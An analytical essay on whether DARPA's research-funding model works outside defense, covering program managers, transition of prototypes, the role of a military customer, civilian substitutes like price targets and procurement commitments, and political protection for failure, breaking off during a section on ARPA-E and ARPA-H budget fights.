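# Whether the ARPA model can be transplanted outside American defense

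## The ARPA model and its copies

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the part of the US Department of Defense that pays for high-risk research on new technology. It has no laboratories of its own. About a hundred temporary program managers design research programs, choose the companies, universities and laboratories that will do the work, and supervise them closely for a few years before moving on. DARPA funding helped produce the internet, stealth aircraft and GPS receivers small enough for consumer devices. Since 2002, governments have founded several agencies on the same pattern, for homeland security, intelligence, energy, health and general science. Their founders assumed that this way of funding research, the ARPA model, would work outside the Department of Defense, but it is not obvious that it does.

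The United States created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in response to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that reached orbit on October 4, 1957. Defense Secretary Neil McElroy signed the directive establishing it on February 7, 1958. One argument for the agency was that rivalry among the armed services had let the Soviets reach space first, as Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues recount in *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2018). ARPA therefore operated outside the services' research organizations, and after some early criticism it avoided hiring its managers from them.

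That first ARPA did not look much like the model. In their *Introduction* to a volume on the agency, Windham and Van Atta write that President Eisenhower assigned it space, missile defense and the detection of nuclear tests. NASA soon took over most of the space work, and about half of ARPA's staff left for NASA or went back to the services. ARPA's smaller programs in materials, information technology and behavioral science came only from 1961 on, under Jack Ruina, the first scientist to direct it. Ruina hired the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider, whose office went on to build the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The flat organization and the freedom for managers that later agencies set out to copy developed in that decade. "Defense" was added to the name in 1972, and the agency's practice has changed several times since.

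DARPA lists a budget of $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026 and a request of $5.039 billion for 2027. In its financial report for fiscal 2024, DARPA (2024) counted about 250 government employees, nearly 100 of them program managers, overseeing some 300 research projects. The budget works out to more than $40 million a year for each program manager. Overhead takes about 5 percent, according to Grayson (2020) in *DARPA's Innovation Model*, a set of slides by the head of one of the agency's technical offices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), 62 percent of the research money in fiscal 2020 went to industry, 18 percent to universities, 11 percent to federal laboratories and other government performers, and the rest to nonprofits, federally funded research centers and foreign entities. DARPA accounted for 3.3 percent of the Pentagon's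 research and development budget in 2021. A DARPA program ends in a proof-of-concept prototype, and somebody else has to turn that into a weapon or a product, a step that DARPA staff call transition.

### The life of a program

A program starts when DARPA hires a program manager. Current managers and office directors often notice promising researchers through their work and persuade them to join. Since 1998 Congress has let DARPA appoint scientists and engineers for terms of up to six years, outside the usual civil service rules on hiring and pay. Recruits come mid-career from universities, companies or other parts of government. Grayson puts the typical stay at about four years, and the Congressional Research Service reports that roughly a quarter of the managers turn over each year.

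A new program manager inherits no program and must find one. He or she looks for "white space", meaning a technical problem that matters to the agency's mission, where nobody is working effectively and a limited sum could make a difference. At DARPA, the manager goes back and forth between military liaisons, who know what the services need, and scientists, who know what might be possible. The manager flies groups of researchers in for workshops and can pay for small "seedling" studies, which are supposed to move a concept, in DARPA's words, from "disbelief" to "mere doubt." At ARPA-E, the energy agency, where the same official is called a program director, this process can take up to 18 months of a 36-month contract. Most directors there create one program during their tenure.

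The next step is the pitch. DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, both assess proposed programs using the Heilmeier questions, a checklist from George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977. The questions include what is new in the approach, who will care if it succeeds, and how to tell halfway through whether it is working. DARPA's director and deputy director approve each new program. In answers to prospective bidders, DARPA (2024) described a Tech Council that approves the funding. At ARPA-E, the leadership either accepts the idea or asks the program director to explore it further.

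Programs often start with a numerical target. In 2010 ARPA-E launched GRIDS, a program on storing electricity for the power grid, and would consider only concepts with a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. That was far below the cost of storage at the time, and the figure later became the industry's benchmark. Azoulay and colleagues give $30 million, split evenly among ten teams, as an example of an ARPA-E program's size. DARPA's programs likewise run to tens of millions of dollars over three to five years. The program manager writes the call for proposals, sometimes introduces people who ought to team up, and picks the winners. When Robert Taylor awarded the ARPANET contract, he passed over the large defense contractor Raytheon for an assembled team that included the firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, which he thought was a better cultural fit.

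The teams, which the agencies call "performers," report every quarter. The manager comments on their progress and, at ARPA-E, frequently rewrites milestones, budgets and deadlines. Some milestones are go/no-go points, where a project that misses its target can lose its funding. At ARPA-E, budgets and project lengths were more likely to grow than to shrink. Projects with good quarterly ratings tended to get more money, and projects that missed major milestones were far more likely to end early.

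A program that has achieved what people at DARPA call its "technical miracle" may get further money from a Transition Council to help it spread. Otherwise the funds go to other priorities and the manager usually leaves. DARPA warned in a notice on its archive of finished programs that former managers "may no longer be available to answer questions about their work." Some managers leave sooner than they might like because the timetable is tight. ARPA-E's projects typically run for three years, so a director who has spent half of a three-year contract on design needs an extension to see them through. Without one, a successor has to supervise the end of projects that someone else designed.

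### Four elements

Azoulay and colleagues reduce the ARPA model to four elements, which they drew from DARPA and ARPA-E: organizational flexibility, bottom-up program design, discretion in selecting projects, and active management of them.

Organizational flexibility covers most of what a legislature can write into law. ARPA-E's director reports directly to the Secretary of Energy. All its program directors report to a single deputy, and the much larger DARPA has only one more layer, its technical offices. Flexibility also includes fast hiring, fixed terms, and other transaction authority, which Congress first gave DARPA in 1989. This authority allows an agency to sign research agreements that are neither procurement contracts nor grants and are exempt from the procurement regulations. It is meant to attract companies that will not accept ordinary government contracting, and it lets the two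 sides negotiate terms such as intellectual property.

The remaining elements all concern the program manager, a single official who chooses the problem, picks the teams and keeps control of the work after the money has gone out. Under an ordinary peer-reviewed grant, a researcher has the idea, a panel of other researchers scores it, and the winner runs the project more or less as he or she likes. Program managers at the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic science outside medicine, generally inherit their programs, must convene review panels, and choose mostly by the panels' rankings, according to the Congressional Research Service.

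Bottom-up design is a matter of degree. Leaders can steer an agency's programs through hiring, for example by recruiting someone with a geology background in the hope of a program on geothermal energy. Grayson shows that DARPA's portfolio comes both from the top, through an office strategy and an annual planning cycle, and from the managers' own initiatives, which arrive year-round.

There is some hard evidence on how managers use their discretion to choose projects. DARPA's managers may skip outside review. ARPA-E collects reviews, but its directors treat them as advice. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney calculated what the cutoff would have been if ARPA-E had funded the proposals with the highest average scores. About half of the projects it funded between 2009 and 2015 fell below that cutoff, as Azoulay and colleagues report. Reviewers also disagreed more about the chosen projects than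 about those that average scores would have selected. The argument for letting one person overrule a panel is that averaging favors proposals nobody objects to, and studies of peer review have found a bias against novel ones. The ARPA-E figures show that directors use their freedom, but not that they chose better than the panels would have.

Active management is the element with the most awkward evidence against it. Scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a philanthropy that lets its researchers change direction, published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists whose grants from the National Institutes of Health tied them to aims set in advance. If freedom helps researchers explore, a manager with quarterly reviews ought to get in the way. Azoulay and colleagues answer that in the ARPA model the manager does the exploring, choosing projects across a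 field and revising those choices, while the teams carry out parts of the search. That seems right as a description, but the arrangement depends heavily on the manager, since a mediocre one limits ten teams instead of one.

They also suggest that the four elements depend on one another. An official who is free to make controversial choices needs the power to end projects that go wrong, and people good enough to make those choices will expect to have that power. If so, an agency that adopts only the convenient elements could get less than a proportional share of the benefits. This is still a conjecture, and the paper calls the interactions "as yet unexplored." All four authors had also worked on the National Academies' review of ARPA-E, so they knew that agency unusually well but were not outsiders to it. DARPA has been harder to study. As of 2018, only two academic researchers had ever had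 access to its internal archives, so much of what scholars know about its managers comes from interviews.

### The clones

Agencies that borrowed ARPA's name or design now cover much of what governments want from research. The budgets below come from the Department of Energy's *Advanced Research Projects Agency* justification to Congress for fiscal 2027 and from ARPA-H's *Congressional Justification for Appropriations Committees* (2026).

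| Clone | Sponsor | Start | Mission | Budget, fiscal 2026 (request for 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSARPA | US Department of Homeland Security | 2002 | Fill gaps in the equipment and methods of border, protective and coast guard services | — |
| IARPA | US Director of National Intelligence | 2006–07 | Breakthroughs in collecting and analyzing intelligence | — |
| ARPA-E | US Department of Energy | 2009 | Cut energy imports and emissions, raise efficiency | $350 million ($200 million) |
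| ARPA-H | US Department of Health and Human Services | 2022 | Better health through research too risky for industry and ordinary funders | $1.5 billion ($945 million) |
| ARIA | British government | 2023 | Breakthroughs across science and technology | — |

Budget requests do not reliably predict what Congress will appropriate. The White House also asked for $945 million for ARPA-H in fiscal 2026, and Congress appropriated $1.5 billion. Still, the administration's 2027 proposal favored DARPA over the two civilian agencies, with 17 percent more for DARPA, 37 percent less for ARPA-H and 43 percent less for ARPA-E.

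### What would count as a transplant

Moving the ARPA model to a new field can mean copying its rules, reproducing its behavior, or matching its results.

Copying the rules means giving a new agency the same legal powers and organization. ARPA-H has nearly all of these. Its managers serve terms of three to six years, it has other transaction authority and streamlined hiring, and it uses go/no-go milestones and the Heilmeier questions. Anyone can verify this from a statute and a staffing table. In this sense the model has already been copied outside defense, and this mainly required a willing legislature.

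Reproducing the behavior is harder, because the rules allow it but do not require it. A manager with full legal freedom may still follow the review panel, choose the problem the director is known to like, and let a failing project continue because ending it would cause a dispute. DARPA's own managers worked under closer supervision and stricter milestones in the 2000s than in the 1990s. Finding out what managers actually do requires internal records, such as ARPA-E's review scores. Those scores show real discretion in a civilian agency, but in a modified form. ARPA-E uses outside reviewers, which Azoulay and colleagues attribute to clean energy being more politically exposed than defense.

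Matching DARPA's results would mean producing technologies that transform an industry or a public service about as often, for the money, as DARPA has. Claims of success tend to treat evidence that an agency behaves like DARPA as evidence that it gets similar results. In the letter that opens ARPA-H's 2027 budget request, the director writes that the agency quickly ends projects that miss their milestones, and adds, "This discipline is the ARPA model, and it works." A count of stopped projects could show that ARPA-H has this discipline, but the agency received its first appropriation in 2022 and has not existed long enough to show that the model works. ARPA-E started more than a decade before ARPA-H, yet it had no success on the scale of the internet or GPS when Azoulay and colleagues wrote in 2018. They point out that even an excellent new battery might take decades to show up in the market.

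Results also depend on people the agency does not control. DARPA can hope that the armed services will buy what it has paid to develop, but most of the clones have no such customer inside the government. ARPA-E's budget is also about a twelfth of DARPA's, so nobody should expect as many breakthroughs from it. An agency whose managers behave exactly as DARPA's do could still have little to show after ten years, through bad luck or because no company wanted its prototypes, and rewriting its rules would not help.

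## The military customer and the adoption of civilian technology

Some people who know DARPA well think that having the armed services in the same department sets it apart from its civilian clones more than any difference in the rules. The term "military customer" covers several kinds of help: knowledge of the problem, places to test, a share of the development costs, a first order at a high price, and the money to produce at scale. A civilian agency may be able to find some of these elsewhere but not others.

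The military gave stealth aircraft a problem to solve, places to test, development money, a buyer and the money to scale up. In the 1970s the Pentagon's leaders wanted a way through Soviet air defenses, so DARPA's managers knew what problem they had to solve. Lockheed and Northrop tested rival models at an Air Force radar range in New Mexico. Lockheed won, and its small demonstrator, Have Blue, first flew at a secret base in Nevada in December 1977. The Air Force shared the cost of the demonstrator with DARPA. In 1978 it ordered an operational version, the F-117, and by 1990 it had bought 59 of them at more than $40 million each, for a mission that no private buyer had. GPS needed even more money to scale up, because its receivers don't work without satellites. The Air Force paid for a constellation of 24, which it completed in the 1990s.

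The Pentagon requested nearly $180 billion for research, development and testing in fiscal 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026). DARPA's budget for that year is about a fortieth of that amount. More than $40 billion of the request was for advanced components and prototypes, the stage after most of DARPA's work. Arati Prabhakar, a former DARPA director, said this later investment by the services and their acquisition programs was as important as DARPA's early funding, DefenceTalk reported.

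The Pentagon was often a reluctant buyer. The armed services showed little interest in stealth at first, and William Perry, the Pentagon's research chief under Defense Secretary Harold Brown, gave it the backing it needed. The services also held back the Predator and Global Hawk drones after DARPA had proved the concept, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense had to use a separate program to get them to combat units.

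Some of this resistance follows from DARPA's role. According to *Lessons from DARPA's Experience* (Van Atta, Windham and Bonvillian, 2019), work is not for DARPA if the military has a defined requirement for it, and so a known way of getting it. DARPA program managers therefore often have to persuade the military to adopt something it has not asked for. With stealth, DARPA had the support of a senior official with authority over the military, whereas the Secretary of Energy has no such authority over electric utilities.

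### A single customer or a clear mission

At a 2006 House committee hearing on whether Congress should create ARPA-E, the economist David Mowery argued that DARPA's success depended on a clear mission and on having the military as its "single customer," as Azoulay and colleagues recount. A single customer would help because a program manager would have only one set of needs to learn and one organization to persuade. A new battery for the power grid, by contrast, has to suit many utilities, the regulators who approve their spending, and the banks that lend to them.

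A former Director of Defense Research and Engineering, once the Pentagon's top research official, made a more detailed version of the case in a letter to the policy magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, printed in *Getting the Most From New ARPAs* (2024). She argues that a new capability has to fit the customer's existing processes, systems and perhaps even culture, and that program managers need more than technical expertise to know what will fit. DARPA finds out in several ways. Military officers with technical backgrounds take assignments at DARPA and then return to their own branch. The services also co-fund projects and often evaluate DARPA's prototypes themselves. It helps that DARPA and the services both belong to the Department of Defense.

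ARPA-H and ARPA-E are much further removed from their users than DARPA is. The letter points out that the Department of Health and Human Services does not deliver most American health care, and the Department of Energy does not make appliances or run the utilities. Their customers are businesses and ordinary citizens. The letter concludes that the civilian ARPAs need management processes and structures that make an adoptable product more likely, but it does not propose any.

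The contrast is overstated for health. ARPA-H belongs to the Department of Health and Human Services, which also includes Medicare, which insures more than 60 million people, and the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a company may sell a new drug. Neither, however, can tell a hospital what to use. Energy fits the letter's description better. The Department of Energy sells some wholesale hydropower through the Bonneville Power Administration and similar agencies, but companies and public utilities run most of the grid.

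Azoulay and colleagues accept Mowery's argument about the military's mission but reject the argument about its role as a customer. The military was once the main buyer of many technologies it needs, such as computers and microprocessors, but its orders are now a very small part of demand. DARPA has had to find ways to influence those technologies despite this. They conclude that the military's clear mission matters more to DARPA than its role as a customer.

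This is a good answer to the claim that the military has to dominate a market, but a weaker one to the claim that an ARPA needs some buyer close at hand. The Pentagon will still pay for things that nobody else wants, and DARPA has sometimes used its money to give a commercial technology its first customers. When Sun Microsystems started selling workstations in the 1980s, DARPA gave universities funds to buy them. According to Vinod Khosla, one of Sun's founders, academic institutions placed roughly 80 percent of the company's orders in its first year. Azoulay and colleagues themselves call the move from research to development a major challenge, "especially when there is no public customer for the innovation."

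Their account of where an ARPA belongs also contains a tension. They recommend the model for fields, such as energy, where good technologies struggle to reach the market. A new energy technology often needs a lot of capital even for a demonstration, and it has to compete with established suppliers as soon as it goes on sale. In pharmaceuticals, by contrast, startups routinely take drugs through early trials, and larger firms then buy the startups. By this test, energy needs an ARPA more than drug development does. But an ARPA usually stops at a prototype, so its results are most likely to stall in the fields that need it most.

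### DARPA's own transition record

It is hard to tell from DARPA's history how much a customer in the same department helps, because DARPA has kept poor records of what happened to its products.

The most flattering figures come from *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (Richardson, Larriva and Tennyson, 2001), a study that DARPA paid for. It documented 124 unclassified products that had passed from DARPA to the armed services over forty years, about 50 of them in the 1990s. It also followed 18 programs that DARPA had started in fiscal 1991, of which 12, or 67 percent, had transitioned. For comparison, it used a study of commercial product development, which suggested that 18 to 25 percent would be normal for projects at a similar stage.

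The 67 percent transition rate is probably too high as a guide to DARPA in general. Five of the 18 programs were meant specifically to insert technology into military systems, and four were consortia with industry. Among the other nine, the rate was 56 percent. Richardson and colleagues also counted a product as transitioned once a major development program had adopted it, even if no military unit had received it yet. They suspected that the 1991 programs were less risky than DARPA's average. For the Technology Reinvestment Project, a DARPA effort of the 1990s on technologies with both military and commercial uses, the projected rate was 33 percent. However, their earlier list for the decade undercounted successes, since it included only half of those they found when they searched the 1991 programs in detail.

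The study also traced the routes that products took. About 60 percent went straight from DARPA into a service's acquisition system, and 10 percent went to a military laboratory for further work. The remaining 30 percent went through companies that spent significant money of their own, and these products had the highest average impact. This is mildly encouraging for a civilian agency, which has to rely on companies, although the companies in the study could still expect to sell to the military eventually.

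Nearly 90 percent of the successful products had at least reached a prototype demonstration in a realistic setting when they left DARPA. Many military customers still complained that DARPA tended to quit too early, and the study described those customers as often "extremely risk averse."

In *Key Factors Drive Transition of Technologies* (2015), GAO tried to calculate a transition rate for 150 programs that DARPA had completed between fiscal 2010 and 2014, but could not because DARPA defined and assessed transitions inconsistently. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) gives an example from the review, a project to keep algae and barnacles off the hulls of Navy ships. DARPA counted it as a transition because it had moved to follow-on development, while GAO counted it as a failure because the program had lost its funding.

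GAO then examined a random sample of ten programs and identified four factors that helped. The most important were military or commercial demand for the technology and a link to a research area in which DARPA had a lasting interest. Both were generally visible when a program began. Working with transition partners and meeting clearly defined technical goals also helped, but these became visible only once work was under way. Ten cases are too few to establish much about causes, but the finding about demand fits the history of stealth, and a civilian agency could act on it by looking for a likely buyer before funding a program.

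DARPA did not make transition a priority, according to GAO. It left the task to program managers and gave them little training in it. It mostly stayed out of the Pentagon's programs for moving technology into use, saying it could not meet their requirements within a typical program of three to five years. GAO recommended regular reviews of transition plans, more training, and wider publication of technical data. The Pentagon replied that DARPA's director already took part in transition discussions throughout a program and that tailored training worked better. By 2018 GAO had closed all three recommendations as not implemented, although DARPA had by then moved its transition support into a team that reported directly to the director.

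An agency can easily raise its transition rate by choosing less difficult technologies. GAO found in 2013 that the Pentagon's dedicated transition programs, most of which take on fairly mature technologies, reported that over 70 percent of their projects had historically reached a user. DARPA could presumably reach a similar rate the same way, but it would have to give up the kind of work people admire it for.

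DARPA moved somewhat closer to its military customers in the 2000s. Parker's *At the age of 50, it's time for DARPA to rethink its future* reports that program managers had to find advocates in the military or risk losing their funding. The managers sought a memorandum of agreement in which DARPA and a military customer specified how the technology would enter a formal program if the research worked. Critics complained that DARPA was sacrificing long-term research for quick results. A close customer can push an agency to improve what the customer already has, and the agencies modeled on ARPA at least don't face that pressure.

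The Pentagon may eventually have better numbers on transitions. It formally set up a group to track them in February 2024, and that work was still going on in August 2025, according to GAO. But in August 2022 it had widened its definition of transition, which had generally meant adoption by an acquisition program, to include passing a technology to industry or to another government agency. The wider definition will presumably raise the count even if soldiers receive nothing more than before. The Pentagon's budget process also remains slow. Almost two years can pass between proposing a project and funding it, so a service that likes a DARPA prototype may have no money ready for it. Van Atta and colleagues report a worry that the military's routes for adopting new technology have eroded.

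These figures cannot show how much the customer contributes, because nobody has run DARPA without one. But the military does not always buy what DARPA invents. Judging by the 1991 programs and the projection for the Technology Reinvestment Project, roughly a third to two-thirds of efforts do not transition even when the customer is in the same department.

### A price target in place of a buyer

The Department of Energy contained no electric utility that could tell ARPA-E what the power grid needed. Instead, ARPA-E guided GRIDS, its 2010 grid storage program, with a price target of $100 per kilowatt-hour.

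The program aimed for storage as cheap as pumped hydropower, in which a plant pumps water uphill when electricity is plentiful and lets it run back down through turbines later. The price of stored electricity depends heavily on the battery's capital cost. A battery that charges and discharges fully once a day for ten years completes about 3,650 cycles. Leaving out interest, maintenance and losses, a capital cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour of capacity adds just under 3 cents to each kilowatt-hour delivered. A capital cost of $500 adds about 14 cents, more than the average American household paid for a kilowatt-hour in 2010.

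Battery researchers had traditionally concentrated on energy density, the amount of energy a battery holds for its size or weight, which is vital in a phone or a car but much less important in a battery next to a substation. Changing the target to cost led to new ideas. The $100 figure partly substituted for a customer, because researchers could tell from it which problem was worth solving. Azoulay and colleagues argue that an ARPA needs a mission it can break into measurable goals like this one. They doubt that the model would suit the National Institutes of Health's BRAIN Initiative, since nobody can measure how well scientists understand the brain.

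By 2017 the battery company Eos Energy Storage was promoting a system at under $100 per kilowatt-hour. When companies quote an agency's target in their publicity, the agency has had some influence on the industry. But the applicants' figures were projections of what a device might cost in mass production, which a laboratory team can easily get wrong.

Setting a target for a technology does not guarantee that anyone will buy it. Lithium-ion batteries came to dominate new grid storage after years of purchases by electronics and car makers had driven down their cost. Those purchases helped lithium-ion roughly as the Air Force's purchases helped stealth. A new battery chemistry from an ARPA-E program had to compete with batteries that already benefited from years of manufacturing experience, and it had no comparable buyer.

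ARPA-E addresses this problem mainly through its tech-to-market team, whose advisors work with the program directors and help every funded project plan how to commercialize its technology. The plan must cover questions that a research proposal can usually ignore, such as who would buy the product and who would pay for the next stage of development.

In 2017 a National Academies committee that had assessed ARPA-E said that the agency should "reconceptualize" its support for bringing technology to market. The committee wanted this support to vary much more with the program, the performer and the likely path to market, because ARPA-E's performers have different needs. A startup needs investors soon after its award ends, or even before. A professor may want to license a patent and return to research, while an engineer in a large company has to convince a product division. Azoulay and colleagues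 point out that ARPA agencies in general apply one set of practices to teams with very different incentives.

Even a better-designed team could only give advice and make introductions. It could supply some of the knowledge a military customer would have, but it could not buy a product such as a battery. ARPA-E's short projects also leave little time for the advice to have an effect.

### The diffusion objection

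John Paschkewitz and Dan Patt, both former DARPA program managers, think the United States should focus on this later stage instead of creating more ARPAs. In "No, We Don't Need Another ARPA," published in Issues in Science and Technology (2023), they argue that the country's real strategic advantage is its "diffusion capacity," its ability to adopt and spread new technology. They cite research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding showing that in the late 1800s the United States produced innovations more slowly than the European powers but spread them better, and its economy grew remarkably.

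Paschkewitz and Patt think bad incentives are now wasting this advantage. Academic researchers gain little from getting their results used. Most of the big corporate laboratories, which once brought new technology together with engineers and business needs, are gone, and companies now prefer research that brings in revenue within three years. Venture capitalists want very high returns within five to ten years. That suits software, and it has worked in biotechnology, where the share of top-selling drugs developed outside the large pharmaceutical companies rose from 15 to 80 percent in two decades. It worked badly in clean energy, where products took too long and cost too much to develop, and venture investment had collapsed by 2016. A young company that needs to build a factory is often too expensive for venture capital and too risky for a bank.

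The magazine printed three responses in *A Focus on Diffusion Capacity* (2024). The chief executive of Speculative Technologies, a private organization on the ARPA pattern, wrote that program managers are free to work on manufacturing and partnerships if a technology needs them. The chief executive also said that DARPA had led SEMATECH, the semiconductor consortium that Paschkewitz and Patt recommend as a model for spreading technology. That seems to give DARPA too much credit. According to Azoulay and colleagues, 14 American chip companies formed SEMATECH in 1987, when the industry was planning to buy most of its equipment from Japanese suppliers. The government matched the industry's money with $100 million a year for five years and sent it through DARPA. DARPA was an important backer, but the companies already had a strong reason to cooperate and were ready to use the results.

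The chief technology officer of MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, wanted another ARPA for critical technologies such as semiconductors, quantum computing and artificial intelligence. It would not serve any particular federal mission. The proposal is bold because the agency would lack both the single customer and the clear mission that Mowery thought DARPA needed, and a program manager could not work out what to build from the goal of "American competitiveness" alone.

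An official in charge of technology licensing and startups at Columbia University gave the most useful response by narrowing the problem to certain fields. The path from laboratory to market works fairly well in software, biotechnology and medical devices, but is more difficult in materials, climate technology and computer hardware. Products in those fields take a lot of capital and many years, profit margins are often thin, and many inventions are only components of somebody else's system.

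With that correction, Paschkewitz and Patt have a strong point. Another agency making prototypes of energy hardware may only add to the number waiting for money. But they do not show that the country already has enough good prototypes, or that the same money would do more if spent on diffusion. ARPA-E's $350 million a year is useful for research but would be very little for building factories.

### Substitutes for procurement

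Some policies can partly substitute for a military customer. An advance market commitment, in which a government promises to buy a set quantity of a product that does not exist yet, is the closest to a military order. Paschkewitz and Patt give the American purchases of COVID-19 vaccines as an example. Such a promise can supply the first order, and investors may lend against it to pay for production. It can also be expensive. Suppose the government had promised in 2010 to buy a million kilowatt-hours of new types of grid storage at $200 each, twice the GRIDS target. Full delivery would have cost $200 million, more than half of what ARPA-E now receives in a year, although the government would have owed nothing if no one had delivered.

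An advance commitment also requires the buyer to describe the product beforehand. A buyer can do this for a vaccine against a known virus, or for a battery with a target cost and lifetime, but nobody could have written a sensible purchase contract for the internet in 1966. The Pentagon can change its requirements after seeing a prototype, and that flexibility is hard to write into a contract with unknown suppliers.

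Regulators can create demand without spending public money. In 2013 California's utility commission ordered the state's three large investor-owned utilities to procure 1,325 megawatts of storage by 2020. That gave storage companies paying customers, which GRIDS had not been able to do. But a utility under such an order will usually choose the cheapest product that a bank will finance, and it has little reason to risk buying an unfamiliar one. Government approval of a drug does not oblige anyone to buy it, but Paschkewitz and Patt note that approval gives biotechnology investors an assessment of the technical risk, and the market for a drug is usually clear.

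In health care, insurers come closest to having a procurement budget. Medicare can pay for a treatment on an enormous scale for years, and a company that expects coverage can use that prospect to raise money. But insurers generally want evidence that a treatment works before they pay for it, so they do not fund early prototypes. Nor do they help a program manager choose a problem, as a military officer on assignment at DARPA can. ARPA-H could try to get that advice by talking to Medicare's staff before a program starts, which would cost little and fit GAO's finding that demand is usually visible at the beginning.

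Investors can pay for the years between a prototype and a product, but they need to believe somebody will eventually buy the product. Philanthropic or unusually patient funds, such as Breakthrough Energy Ventures, will wait longer than ordinary venture capitalists. Paschkewitz and Patt doubt that this approach can grow much, because it depends on a small number of multibillionaires. They prefer blended finance, in which the government invests alongside private investors or guarantees part of a loan, so that investors keep the possible gains and face smaller losses. They also praise the tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which made battery manufacturing in the United States look potentially profitable. Congress cut back many of the act's clean-energy credits in 2025, and a company that had planned around them had no signed order to make up for the loss.

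Test sites are probably the easiest part of the military's role to replace. Paschkewitz and Patt recommend following the example of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, NASA's predecessor, which ran wind tunnels and test aircraft in the 1920s and 1930s. It published its results as data tables and blueprints that engineers at any aircraft company could use directly, without financing the companies or buying their planes. Some of the Department of Energy's seventeen national laboratories could test a new battery long enough to give a cautious utility, or its bank, a reason to consider it.

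## Political protection for failure

An ARPA has to keep its funding through years when most of what it funds fails. Adam Russell, a former DARPA program manager who led ARPA-H in its first months, describes an unofficial consensus that roughly 5 to 30 percent of programs should succeed. In his essay for Issues in Science and Technology (2023), he also points out that these agencies have few career officials to defend them. The successes tend to arrive late, so legislators, who vote on the budget every year, see the failures first. As Azoulay and colleagues note, a single success can justify many failures, but politicians have to decide an agency's future before anyone can measure how often a one-in-a-thousand idea turns up.

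A small agency is more exposed to political attack over failed programs than a large one. ARPA-E has about 15 program directors, who each start roughly one program every three years, so about 20 programs begin during a presidential term. If each program has an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance that all 20 fail is 36 percent. If DARPA's 100 or so managers each start one program in four years, the chance that all of those programs fail is below 1 percent. DARPA can also point to the internet when a senator asks about a failed program, while a new agency has no past successes to cite.

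### The national security argument

One explanation for DARPA's survival is that it belongs to the Pentagon. Both American parties want a technically superior military, secrecy hides some of the failures, and DARPA's budget is too small a part of the Pentagon's to attract much attention.

The evidence for the first of these claims is fairly good. The Department of Energy runs both ARPA-E and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested 29 percent more for nuclear security than in 2026 and 43 percent less for ARPA-E. The House Appropriations Committee proposed smaller changes in the same directions, a 7 percent increase and a 14 percent cut, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026).

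That comparison concerns spending in general. Two events in August 2011 offer a closer comparison of how failures are treated. DARPA lost an experimental hypersonic glider, the HTV-2, about nine minutes into a flight over the Pacific, having lost the first one in 2010. Later that month Solyndra, a solar panel maker with a $535 million loan guarantee from the Department of Energy, shut down. House Republicans investigated Solyndra for about a year, and it became an issue in the 2012 presidential election. By 2014 the department's loan program had earned more in interest than it had lost on bad loans, but few people remember that. The glider's loss caused no comparable political trouble, and the Pentagon went on to spend far more on hypersonic weapons. Solyndra was an unusually tempting target because President Obama had toured its factory to promote clean energy. Even so, a failed glider seems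 unlikely to become an election issue in the same way.

Secrecy clearly helped the stealth program. Both Have Blue demonstrators crashed, one in 1978 and the other in 1979, before the public knew the program existed. But DARPA announces much of its work, including the HTV-2 flights, and it can avoid scrutiny without classifying anything. GAO, for instance, could not calculate a transition rate because DARPA's records were inconsistent. Russell thinks ARPAs in general have a reason to keep weak records of failure, because "an agency can't be attacked for what it isn't set up to know." A civilian agency can protect itself this way too, but it then learns little from its failures.

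The size of the Pentagon's budget explains less of DARPA's political protection. DARPA takes about half a percent of that budget, but ARPA-E takes a similarly small share of the Department of Energy's, about 0.7 percent ($350 million of $49 billion), and two administrations have still tried to cut or close it.

### Vietnam and Total Information Awareness

DARPA has lost its political protection at least twice. During the Vietnam War, ARPA moved money from long-term research to military applications, and many members of Congress came to distrust the Pentagon's role in universities. Senator Mike Mansfield, a Democrat who opposed the war, sponsored a provision in the defense authorization act for fiscal 1970 requiring military research to have a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function." Congress softened the wording a year later, but the pressure continued. In 1972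 ARPA handed its materials laboratories at a dozen universities to the National Science Foundation. Azoulay and colleagues link the restriction to a stricter military focus at DARPA that lasted through George Heilmeier's time as director.

Mansfield's provision did not punish ARPA for failed research. The materials laboratories were well regarded, but Mansfield thought civilian agencies should pay for such work. ARPA had part of the freedom that later agencies tried to copy because Congress in the early 1960s rarely questioned whether a project was really military.

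The second case is Total Information Awareness, a program DARPA began after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to find signs of terrorist plots in huge collections of data, such as travel bookings, purchases and communications. John Poindexter, a former national security adviser, ran the office in charge. A jury had convicted him of lying to Congress in the Iran-Contra affair, though an appeals court had overturned the verdict. Newspapers and civil liberties groups attacked the program as mass surveillance, and in early 2003 Congress barred its use on Americans without further approval. That July, two senators publicized another of the office's projects, a market in which traders could have bet on political events in the Middle East, possibly including assassinations. The Pentagon canceled the market the next day. Poindexter resigned, and Congress closed his office that fall.

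DARPA itself came through almost unharmed. Its overall funding held steady during the 2000s, and its director, Tony Tether, stayed for several more years. Congress allowed parts of the research to continue in classified programs aimed at foreigners, and the journalist Shane Harris reported in 2006 that key components had moved to ARDA, an intelligence research office that later became part of IARPA. Secrecy thus protected work that the public had rejected, which is a serious argument against copying this form of protection.

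In both cases Congress objected to the purpose of the research, regardless of whether it worked. National security seems to protect DARPA much better from blame for failed programs than from objections to the purpose of its programs. A security mission alone is also not enough to protect an agency, since HSARPA had one and lost support within a few years.

### The budget fights over ARPA-E and ARPA-H

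The first Trump administration proposed closing ARPA-E in each of its four budget requests, for fiscal 2018 through 2021. Congress refused each time and raised the agency's appropriation from $306 million in fiscal 2017 to $427 million in fiscal 2021, with help from Republicans such as Lamar Alexander, who chaired the Senate subcommittee responsible for the Department of Energy's budget. In 2017 the department held back $91 million of ARPA-E's money in anticipation of closing it. GAO found that this broke the law on withholding appropriated funds, and the department released the money.

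The second Trump administration has asked for deep cuts instead, and has had more success with ARPA-E than with ARPA-H.

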